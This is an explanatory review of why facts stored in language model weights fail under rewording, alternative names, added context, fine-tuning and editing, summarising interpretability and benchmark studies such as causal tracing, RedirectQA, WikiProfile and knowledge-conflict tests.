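# Why facts stored in language model weights are fragile under rewording, new context, fine-tuning and editing

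## How a language model stores a fact, and what fragile means here

A language model is a neural network that continues text: from the words so far, it computes how probable each possible next word is. Developers train it on very large collections of text, and in the course of that training the network also picks up facts. Given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a good model continues with "Seattle", and it needs no search engine or document to do so. The facts that a model can give in this way, from its weights alone, make up its parametric knowledge. (The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts.)

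The facts stored in a language model's weights, called its parametric knowledge, are less dependable than entries in a database. A model may name the right city in answer to a question, then a wrong one after a user rewords the question or puts other text before it, a developer trains the model further, or someone edits a different fact in its weights. Several competing explanations differ over where in the network a fact is stored and how it is retrieved, so this section first describes storage and retrieval.

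### From text to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector the model computes for it there. GPT-2 XL, an open model from 2019 used in much of the early research, has 48 layers, 1.5 billion weights and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

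Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: every token takes in a weighted mixture of its own hidden state and those of the tokens before it. The feed-forward block, which many papers call an MLP, transforms each token's hidden state separately. Both parts add their results to what is already there:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

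Much later layers can therefore still use what an early layer writes. Along the way, normalization rescales the hidden state to a standard size, so when something large enters the hidden state, everything else in it, including information about a fact, shrinks in proportion.

After the last layer, the model uses the final token's hidden state to score every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The answer is usually the most probable token. So the model can stop stating a fact because a rival answer now scores slightly higher, even if the original answer's score has hardly changed.

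### One fact on its way through the layers

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). To find out which hidden states carry such a fact, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a method called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt normally, then again with random noise added to the subject's name, which tends to spoil the answer. Then they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state from the normal run, and measured how far the right answer recovered. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, restored 8.7 of those points. At this token position, feed-forward blocks had a peak effect of 6.6 points,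 compared with 1.6 for attention.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) took the opposite approach in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They blocked parts of the computation in GPT-2 and in GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion weights, and looked at what stopped working. Their three-step account of recall is now the usual one.

Recall starts at the last token of the subject's name, where early feed-forward blocks add information related to the subject to the hidden state. For "Iron Man", the prominent tokens in the hidden state at layer 40 of GPT-2 included Marvel, Ultron and Stark. In the upper layers, close to half of the fifty most prominent tokens in such a state also occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention in the same way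 reduced it by less than 30%.

Meanwhile, the words that express the relation ("is located in the city of") pass their information to the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. Blocking that route lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. Finally, in the middle and upper layers, attention at the last position extracts the fitting attribute from the enriched subject, and blocking this route lowered the probability by up to 60%. At least one attention update had the final answer as its top token for 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward updates. The answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention does some selecting here rather than just passing along the top-ranked token.

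If this is roughly right, recall can fail at several steps while the fact stays in the weights. An unusual form of the name may trigger less enrichment. An odd phrasing of the relation may lead the model to retrieve the wrong attribute, and other text in the prompt may compete for attention. These are inferences, since Geva and colleagues analysed only prompts that the models answered correctly.

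### Feed-forward blocks as a memory of keys and values

Feed-forward blocks hold about two thirds of a transformer's weights. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed a description of what those weights do. Each block consists of two matrices, or tables of numbers, with a simple nonlinear step between them. The rows of the first matrix act as keys. The block compares the incoming hidden state with every key, and a better match gives a larger coefficient. The rows of the second matrix act as values, and the block returns the sum of the values, each multiplied by its coefficient.

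To see what the keys respond to, the researchers sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. Graduate students then examined the 25 text snippets that activated each key most strongly, and found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers these were mostly surface patterns, such as a shared last word, while the upper layers had more keys for topics, such as television shows. This suggests that rewording may affect what the model retrieves, because part of its memory responds to exact words.

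*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example in which a single weight links a "Golden Gate Bridge" neuron to an "in San Francisco" neuron. Real blocks are more complicated. In the Wikipedia model, a typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory.

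Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix as one whole instead of going neuron by neuron. In their version the memory comes down to one formula:

v = W k

Here the key k is the vector that identifies the subject inside the layer, W is the second matrix of the block, and the value v is the vector the layer returns, which contains the subject's stored properties. The single matrix W has to return a suitable value for every key, and it can do this only approximately.

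This makes stored facts fragile for two reasons. First, the key changes with the text in front of the subject, so Meng and colleagues averaged it over 50 short random texts to get a usable one. Second, all the facts in a layer share W, so giving one key a new value generally changes the values of other keys too. This effect is larger for keys that point in more similar directions.

### How far the account holds

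The broad outline of how GPT models store and retrieve facts is well supported. Two different experiments, restoring hidden states and blocking connections, both point to feed-forward blocks at the last token of the subject, and to attention later on. The exact location of a fact is less well established.

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of experiment on 17 models with up to 14 billion weights. GPT models and most of the LLaMA models (Meta's open family) fitted the usual account. In Alibaba's Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, early attention layers played a much larger part. Their own evidence is mixed. When they cut the most influential attention layer of Qwen-2.5-1.5B out of the causal trace, the effect fell by only 8.25%, compared with 83.55% when they cut the corresponding feed-forward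 layer. They attribute the small drop to attention's ability to route information around a gap, and they rely instead on a harsher test that completely blocks the output of several layers. But one of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results on that test.

More recent work on Qwen partly supports the idea of early recall at the subject. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports individual neurons in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B that each respond to one person or thing, even when the words used for it vary. Suppressing such a neuron made the model lose facts about that person or thing in particular. The signal was weaker and less consistent in other model families. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives mathematical constructions in which a feed-forward block selects the right attribute, and others in which attention does so without a feed-forward block. Since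 both are possible, where this selection happens probably depends on the model and its training.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found many of them outside the layers that editing methods usually change. When they edited facts at various layers, the edits worked no better where tracing had found the fact. After controlling for the choice of layer, they found that the tracing results explained only 0.1% of the variation in editing success. Tracing shows which hidden states carry a fact during recall, but not necessarily where the fact is stored. Geva and colleagues also found subject-to-attribute links in the weights of attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention), for about 30% of the cases in which GPT-2's attention extracted the answer. The claim that facts are stored in the early feed-forward layers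 is therefore at best a fair first approximation for some models.

### How facts get in, and how developers change them

Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a model learns most of its facts by predicting the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller set of text, for instance to make it follow instructions or teach it about a company's products. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Knowledge editing changes chosen weights so that the model gives a new answer for one fact, often by a direct calculation on W.

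### What counts as fragile

People judge how well language models store facts by comparing them to knowledge bases, which are structured stores of facts that one can query. Petroni et al. (2019) asked whether language models could serve as knowledge bases and built a test, LAMA, that turns facts into fill-in-the-blank statements. It scores a model by how highly it ranks the true word among all the words in a fixed list. Without any fine-tuning, BERT, a model trained to fill in blanks, held relational knowledge competitive with that of older systems built for the purpose.

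Within months, *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) raised doubts by putting a misleading word in front of statements that the large version of BERT had completed correctly, such as "Talk?" before "Birds can". The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) reports that BERT's accuracy dropped sharply when researchers added irrelevant statements or negations, and that some of its correct answers may have been guesses from shallow cues. Of these additions, only a negation should change the answer.

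A stored fact is fragile, in the sense used here, if the model's answer changes under any of four disturbances that should not affect it. The first is rewording the question, or using another name for the same thing. The second is adding text to the prompt that has no bearing on the answer. The third is training the model further on material that does not contradict the fact. The fourth is editing the weights to change another fact, one with a different subject or relation.

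An edit to a fact can be fragile because it changes too few of the model's answers or too many. Suppose someone edits a model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris. The model should then answer "Paris" however the question is worded, even when unrelated text comes before it. If asked which country the Space Needle is in, it should answer "France". It should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

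### Five explanations to test

The access-failure explanation is that the fact is still encoded but the query fails to retrieve it. A fact is encoded if the model produces it under at least one favourable condition, and recalled if the model produces it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measures this distinction. It counts a fact as encoded if the model usually supplies it when given the original Wikipedia passage up to that point, and as known only if the model usually answers all of four questions about it, in two phrasings and two directions. A model might complete the statement that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club and still fail when asked which band first played there. If the access-failure explanation is right, a lost fact should come back under better conditions, such as a different prompt or some reasoning before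 the answer, without anyone supplying it again. Calderon and colleagues find that leading models encode far more facts than they recall.

Wording-bound storage is the possibility that a model stores a fact only together with the phrasings in its training text. If so, recall should get worse as a query's wording moves further from those phrasings, and a fact learned from varied texts should survive rewording better than one repeated many times in the same sentence. Worse recall alone doesn't show that storage is wording-bound, because the weights might hold the fact in a general form that a query in unfamiliar words fails to retrieve. Distinguishing these explanations requires controlling the training text.

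One view is that models keep separate copies of a fact, in different parameters for different kinds of question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tracked facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public snapshots from every stage. If the model had one common store, a fact available for open questions should also be available for multiple choice as soon as the model can do multiple choice. In 47.9% of the fact and task pairs they tested, the fact was not available when a common store would predict. If the copies are separate, an edit made for one kind of question can leave answers to the others unchanged. Elhelo and colleagues conclude that inconsistent answers originate in how facts are stored, not in how the model accesses them, which is close to the opposite of how Calderon and colleagues interpret similar behaviour.

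Interference happens when facts share parameters, so that a change made for one alters others. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this in a small model of keys and values. The keys share a component, so each training step on new facts also pushes the hidden states of the old facts in a common direction. Normalization then shrinks what distinguishes the old facts, and the model drifts towards the new answers. Subtracting the common push recovers most of the old facts. Smaller changes specific to each fact also build up, and these do lasting damage. If interference is the cause, the harm should depend on how the new material overlaps with the old. Interference can also cause an access failure, so both explanations can apply at once.

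Finally, some of the fragility may come from the test or from the editing method. A fill-in-the-blank prompt can have several reasonable completions when the scorer accepts only one, so Calderon and colleagues added a direct question to their encoding test. An editing method may compute a poor key or write to an unsuitable layer, and so introduce a fault into the model. If so, the fragility should shrink when researchers use a better test on the same weights or make the same edit with another method.

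## Asking for the same fact in different words

The most direct way to test a stored fact is to ask for it twice, in different words, and compare the answers. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues did this in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021). Their dataset, ParaRel, contains 328 fill-in-the-blank sentences that express 38 relations, each in several ways. For example, a television series "originally aired on" or "premiered on" a network. They put the same subject into each phrasing and counted how often two phrasings produced the same answer, right or wrong. With the large version of BERT, the answers matched only about 61% of the time.

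BERT dates from 2018, and the figure doesn't separate stored facts that the model fails to recall under rewording from facts it never learned. A model that never learned a fact has to guess, and its guesses may change with the phrasing. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem. One changes only the subject's name and looks separately at the facts a model gets right under the usual name. The other checks whether a fact is encoded before asking about it.

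### Other names for the same subject

Wikipedia's redirect pages send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on The New York Times. Editors label many of these pages with the reason for the redirect. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) used 33 of the labels to build RedirectQA, a set of questions about 14,672 facts with 15,888 name variants. The largest group is alternative names and abbreviations, such as "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder. Other groups include different spellings, such as "J M Coetzee" without the full stops, and common errors, such as "Christian Ronaldo". When one name replaces another, the rest of the question and the right answer stay the same.

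The researchers tested 13 models: open ones with 0.4 to 32 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. In every kind of model they tried, changing the name made some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. Spelling variants had the least effect, errors had more, and alternative names and abbreviations had the most. Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially hard. Long forms of a name caused less trouble, possibly because they often contain part of the usual name. Larger models tended to be more consistent than smaller ones of the same family, but not in every category. The results were similar when the researchers reworded the questions, so they don't depend on a single question template.

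In an earlier pilot test, Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, answered 14,489 pairs of questions that differed only in the subject's name. In 23.7% of the pairs, it got one question right and the other wrong. This average understates the problem because it includes the pairs, almost half of the total, in which the model failed under both names. Of the 7,106 pairs it got right under the subject's Wikipedia title, it got about 40% wrong under the other name. Of the pairs it got wrong under the title, it got only about 8% right under the other name.

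Some of these changes are probably luck, because RedirectQA includes questions about occupations and sports, where a guess is often right. Pythia-12B answered "baseball" when asked which sport José García Castro plays, but correctly answered "soccer" when asked about Pepillo II, another name for the same man. The Spanish-sounding nickname makes soccer a good guess. Nishida and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the name in Wikipedia's title isn't always the one that works best for a model, and they may be right.

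A more serious difficulty is that a model may not have stored the fact that two names belong to the same person. If it has never connected Jack Back with David Guetta, it will fail on a question about Jack Back's occupation even if it has stored Guetta's. The researchers tested for such links by asking Pythia-12B directly, for instance, whether NYT is an initialism for The New York Times. The model confirmed only 33% of the true pairs and rejected 71% of the false ones, which is barely better than chance overall. But it confirmed true spelling variants less often (31%) than true alternative names (39%), although spelling variants reduced its accuracy the least when they appeared in questions. So whether the model can confirm a link between two names is a poor guide to whether it can use that link, and the test doesn't show how many of the failures come from missing links.

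If models stored facts separately under each name, accuracy for a name should depend on how often that name occurs in the training text, and not on how often the subject's other names occur. For ten of the models, Nishida and colleagues could count both in the training data or a sample of it. They calculated how strongly each count correlates with accuracy when the other is held constant (a partial correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

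For questions that used the Wikipedia title, Pythia-12B's accuracy had a partial correlation of 0.148 with the subject's total count and −0.009 with the count of the title itself. For questions that used alternative names, the partial correlations were 0.146 with the total count and 0.064 with the count of the name used. Text that uses one name therefore seems to help with questions that use another, which is hard to reconcile with a strict view that facts are stored under particular wordings. But the particular name still matters. In the largest OLMo 2 model (32 billion weights), accuracy on questions with alternative names correlated more with the count of the name used (0.114) than with the total count (0.065). All of these correlations are weak. They also exclude names that the researchers' software never found in the training text, which removed more than 85% of the questions, including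 those with the rarest names.

### Ten questions about each fact

RedirectQA can show that a model answers correctly under one name and not under another, but a fact the model misses under every name in the dataset might still be in its weights. WikiProfile, the benchmark Calderon and colleagues built for their study of encoding and recall, tests for this by giving the model a much stronger hint. It covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each with ten questions.

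One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Two of the ten questions test whether the model encodes this fact. In one, the model gets the opening of the Wikipedia article, up to "along with bassist", and has to continue it. In the other, it gets the same opening followed by a question about the bassist's name. Four more questions omit the passage. Two of them are direct and ask for the item that comes later in the article (Paterson), while the two reverse questions ask for the item that comes first (Love and Money). Each direction has one question close to the article's wording and one in everyday language. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of the previous four.

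Calderon and colleagues had each of 13 models answer every question eight times, with and without thinking (text that a model generates as intermediate reasoning before its answer). Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the answers. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Vague or partly correct answers don't count either way. A model passes a question if g(q) is above 0.5. One pass with the passage makes a fact encoded, and four passes without it make it known. The encoding test always runs without thinking, so that the model can't work out the answer from other facts.

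The table gives the main results for six of the models, as percentages of all facts. The third and fourth columns cover only encoded facts.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
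| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Calderon and colleagues report that frontier models encode 95% to 98% of facts. GPT-5.2 is below that range at 92.1%, and it does worse than the older GPT-5 on every measure here. When answering without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro encodes but fails to recall about 26% of all facts, and GPT-5 about 34%. The newest models in the study are from late 2025, and no study in this section covers models released since mid-2026.

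In Gemma, an open family of models from Google, larger models encode more facts and also recall a larger share of them without thinking, though even the largest recalls fewer than half. The share is about 6% at 1 billion weights, 24% at 4 billion, 37% at 12 billion and 47% at 27 billion. The paper, however, concludes from these models that a larger model stores more facts but doesn't necessarily get better at recalling them. Facts that are encoded but not known rise as a share of all facts, from 13% in the smallest model to about 32% in the largest, but the smallest model encodes too few facts to fail on many.

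### Rare facts and reverse questions

Failures are more common for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-read fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-read fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking. These figures suggest that when a frontier model fails to recall a rare fact, it has usually encoded it. Earlier research had often attributed such failures to a lack of storage capacity.

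The direction of the question also matters. GPT-5 answered both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. Researchers call this kind of asymmetry the reversal curse, after training experiments in which models learned a statement in one direction and couldn't answer questions in the other. The disadvantage disappeared in multiple choice, where nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones and the other four did about equally well.

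Calderon and colleagues infer that models hold the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one, but multiple choice can't quite show this. A model asked which band Bobby Paterson formed, with Love and Money among the options, can check for each band whether Paterson was its bassist, which uses the association only in the direct order. The result does show that the model has the information needed to answer, so the fact isn't missing, but the association may still be stored in only one direction. A model that stored separate copies of the fact for multiple-choice and open questions could also produce this pattern.

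### Does phrasing matter by itself?

Calderon and colleagues compared the questions that stay close to Wikipedia's wording with those in everyday language and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests across models, directions and formats. ParaRel's results would have led one to expect a clear difference.

This doesn't contradict ParaRel, because the tests compare overall success rates. Suppose a model fails on 10% of facts in one phrasing and on a different 10% in the other. Its success rate is 90% both times, but its answers to 20% of the facts depend on the phrasing. Elazar and colleagues counted such disagreements, which a comparison of success rates can't detect. WikiProfile also changes the wording less than RedirectQA does. The everyday version of the Love and Money question has "the three guys from Friends Again" instead of "three former members", but both versions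 give the full names of the band and its predecessor.

Even so, the result counts against the simplest form of wording-bound storage, which predicts that questions reusing the article's words will have an advantage on average. The whole passage does help, which fits a weaker version in which recall depends more on a fact's surroundings than on the exact words of the question. It also fits access failure, since the passage may give the model more to go on. These models may also have learned many of the facts in several phrasings, because a fact prominent enough for Wikipedia usually appears elsewhere in the training text in other words.

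### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

The test for known facts is stricter than the test for encoded facts, because the model must pass all four questions rather than at least one of two. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of the six questions, with or without the passage, and that the questions are independent. It would then count as encoding 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) and knowing 66% of them (0.9⁴). The counting rule alone would produce this 33-point gap, which is about as large as GPT-5's.

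Real questions about the same fact aren't independent, so this exaggerates the effect. The separate results for each direction give a better idea of how much of it remains. GPT-5 answers all four questions correctly for about 65% of the facts it encodes. It fails at least one of the two direct questions for 17% of these facts, although those questions ask for the same answer that it gave with the passage. For 26%, it fails at least one of the two reverse questions, which run in the opposite direction to the article. The recall problem is real, but it would be misleading to say that GPT-5 can't recall a third of what it knows, because one wrong answer out of four is enough to count as a failure.

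The same caution applies to rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro recalls 85% of the popular facts and 63% of the rare ones. If the four questions were independent, success rates of 96% and 89% on each question would produce roughly these results. The four-question rule thus turns a difference of 7 points per question into one of more than 20, while the encoding test, which gives the model two chances, makes differences smaller. The contrast between the small gap in encoding and the large gap in recall therefore comes partly from how the two are defined.

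A second objection is that the model might guess the answer from the passage. The opening of the Love and Money article gives the band's home city, the year it formed and the other members' names, and a model could infer the bassist's name from these without having stored it. When selecting facts, Calderon and colleagues used a model to reject any whose answer someone could guess from the text. They also ran the encoding test with thinking turned off. Finally, they repeated the analysis with a much stricter threshold, counting a fact as encoded only if more than 99% of the gradable answers were correct, and frontier models still encoded nearly all of the facts. Lucky guesses would rarely be that consistent, though a confident inference from the passage could be.

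Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, was given the same passages and encoded only 14.3% of the facts, so the passages can't simply be giving the answers away. But larger models are better at guessing, and the study doesn't directly measure how much better. One could measure this by running the encoding test on facts from after a model's training ended, which the model can't have stored.

Faulty questions are probably a minor issue. The researchers inspected 237 facts where all four frontier models used for this check failed at least one question, and removed 43. They found three more errors in a sample of 50 facts where three of the four models had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write the questions and also marked the answers, which might have favoured Google's models, but a marker based on GPT-5 gave the same marks for 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 answers.

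### How thinking brings facts back

Thinking recovers many of the lost facts, as the access-failure explanation predicts. In models with built-in thinking, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not known without it, compared with at most about 20% of the facts that the models didn't seem to encode. The gains were largest where recall was weakest. Thinking added about 20 points for Gemini 3 Pro on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and it cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

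Calderon and colleagues considered three reasons why thinking might help. It could make the answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by chance. It could let the model derive the answer from other facts. Or it could help the model find a fact it already holds. They ruled out the first for models with built-in thinking, because thinking also raised the share of questions these models answered correctly nearly every time. Gemma models, which have no such training and were only told to reason, were more likely to be right at least once but less likely to be right every time. For them, more varied answers may explain most of the benefit.

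Of the other two explanations, the paper favours better recall, mainly because thinking helped so much more with encoded facts. That comparison is a little weaker than it looks, because the model probably gets only one of the four questions wrong for many encoded facts, so thinking has only one answer to correct. When the model fails a fact even with the passage, it probably gets most of the questions wrong, and thinking has to correct several answers at once.

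In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, whose thinking can be switched on and off without changing the weights. They used 1,000 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 questions about authors, spouses, music labels and manufacturers from EntityQuestions. Their main measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, for k up to 100. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both question sets, and almost doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified.

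With a hundred attempts, a model can get some answers right by luck, especially when the answer is a year. But the researchers chose EntityQuestions relations with so many possible answers that guessing is hard, and accuracy on a single attempt also improved. The improvement did not come from breaking complicated questions into steps either. Questions in SimpleQA-Verified that need several steps or some reasoning benefited no more than simple ones, though this comparison is imprecise because fewer than 100 questions needed several steps.

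They then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Although this filler contains no information, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Ordinary thinking reached about 28% and 57% on nearly the same questions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the model benefits from the extra length and not just from being in thinking mode. For example, the model gave the wrong year for Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame when it answered at once, but the right year after a long stretch of filler.

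The likely reason is that each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers before it has to answer. But more than about 2,000 tokens of filler made results on SimpleQA-Verified worse. This experiment is the strongest behavioral evidence for access failure, because a meaningless sentence can't give away clues, as a source passage might, or derive the answer, as real reasoning might. If the model gives a hard-to-guess answer after such a sentence, that answer must have been in its weights.

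Across repeated attempts, filler never did as well as real thinking, so the content of the thinking must also help. Gekhman and colleagues noticed that the reasoning often lists related facts and seldom works towards the answer in steps. They extracted these facts, removed any that restated the question or stated its answer, and gave the rest to the model in place of its reasoning. The facts clearly helped more than filler of the same length, even with thinking switched off. On EntityQuestions, a short list of facts worked as well as full thinking.

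Their example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. When Gemini 2.5 Flash answered immediately, it named the wrong man. With thinking, it first listed the kings in order and then got the tenth right. The list was enough to produce the right answer even without the statement identifying the tenth king. The researchers call this factual priming. It resembles WikiProfile's encoding test, except that the model writes the helpful passage itself. A list of related facts may also mention the right answer in some other connection, which could act as a hint, so they tested a version with every mention of the answer removed. This version helped less, but more than filler.

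### When the model's own hints are wrong

The model supplies these facts from memory, so some are false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was correct 71.1% of the time when all the facts were true, and 32.2% of the time when at least one was false. On SimpleQA-Verified, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%.

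Much of this difference could reflect hard questions, on which a model makes more mistakes of every kind. The researchers therefore also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts that included false facts in their reasoning were still correct less often, but this evidence is less striking. When the researchers plotted the success rate with false facts against the rate without them, the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. Some questions had only ten attempts of a kind, and random variation in such small groups flattens a fitted line even when there is no real difference. False facts could plausibly cause wrong answers, but the researchers did not insert any deliberately to test this, so the experiment shows only that the two tend to occur together.

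Generating several attempts and choosing among them might reduce the risk. In a simulation, keeping only reasoning whose facts were all correct raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. In practice, an operator would need a search engine to check the facts, and could use it to look up the answer instead. The researchers see more promise in training, where a developer could reward reasoning that contains true facts.

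### Training models to recall better

Developers train models to reason mostly on mathematics and programming, which may not teach them to use reasoning to recall facts well. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested this by adding "think step-by-step" to factual questions for four reasoning models, which raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average. GPT-5.2's accuracy, for instance, rose from 90.8% to 91.5% on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and from 57.0% to 58.1% on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. These gains are small, but they suggest that the models don't reason about facts as well as they could by default.

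On mathematics problems, the same words slightly lowered the scores of three of the four models, which Ma and Hewitt take as a sign that the models already reason well there. The score of GPT-5.2, the strongest model, rose from 90.4% to 91.6%, so for that model the benefit wasn't specific to factual questions.

They then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA questions with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format, not the reasoning. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new TriviaQA questions, and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google that wasn't part of the training. The second gain matters more here because at least part of it probably comes from better recall. Training on quiz questions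 can teach a model some new facts, but those facts are unlikely to cover what people searched for.

The trained model's reasoning doesn't show how it does this. The reasoning was only slightly longer than before (107 tokens on average, up from 94), and the model often reached the right answer sooner. On the original SimpleQA, whose questions are meant to be hard, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant. GPT-OSS-20B is much smaller than the frontier models Calderon and colleagues tested, and it may never have stored most of those facts.

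## Asking with other text in the prompt

When a model thinks before answering, it adds text to its own prompt, and this often helps it recall a fact. Text from other people, such as a document or a user's objection, can have the opposite effect. A model's weights don't change while it answers, so nothing in a prompt can delete a fact from them. If a model answers a question correctly when the prompt contains nothing else, but wrongly when other text is added, that text has either outweighed the fact or kept the model from recalling it. But a model that never stored the fact may also repeat whatever the prompt says. To tell these cases apart, researchers also have to ask the question without the added text, either beforehand or in a new conversation.

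### Documents that contradict the fact

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, used a method called entity substitution. They took questions that came with a passage containing the answer, and replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name of the same kind. A passage about the First World War, for example, now had the United States declaring war on Taiwan instead of Germany. They kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

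M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is how often the model still gives the original answer, and p_s is how often it gives the substitute. Their main model was T5, an older Google model, which they trained on Natural Questions. At best, it gave the substitute in little more than half of cases. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and often gave a third answer. The ratio increased as model size grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights.

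The original passage contains the answer, so a correct first answer doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. Substitution can also produce odd text, which a model might ignore partly because it makes little sense. Human graders judged 84% of the substituted passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals.

Recent models follow contradicting text much more readily. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions from PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. Each model answered every question alone, then with a sentence containing a wrong answer in front of it. In another version, the model answered first, and the next message presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed. A smaller test of 100 questions told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The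 table shows percentages of all questions.

| Model | Correct with no document | Followed the sentence alone | Followed it after answering first | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 72.5 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 63 |

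The first column affects how to read the others, because the models got roughly 40% to 60% of the questions wrong without any document, and following a document on those questions is little evidence of how fragile a stored fact is. Jeripity Venkata also reports separate results for the facts each model had answered correctly. In this version, one message reminded the model of its answer and then gave the contradicting sentence. GPT-5.5 followed the sentence for 98.2% of these facts, Gemini for 96.2%, Claude for 93.2%, DeepSeek for 77.5% and Llama for 56.6%. A single unsupported sentence therefore usually outweighed a fact that the model could recall.

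However, users who give a model a document normally want the model to use it, and the document may be newer than the model's training data. For example, a model trained before the 2026 World Cup final should accept a statement that Spain beat Argentina.

The prompts in the last column of the table address this objection by stating which source the user trusts. With these prompts, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini nearly always stopped following the document, so their usual reliance on it looks more like a response to the task than a failure of recall. Llama still followed the document on 41 of the 100 questions, and DeepSeek on 63. The objection doesn't explain these results, because following the document went against an explicit instruction.

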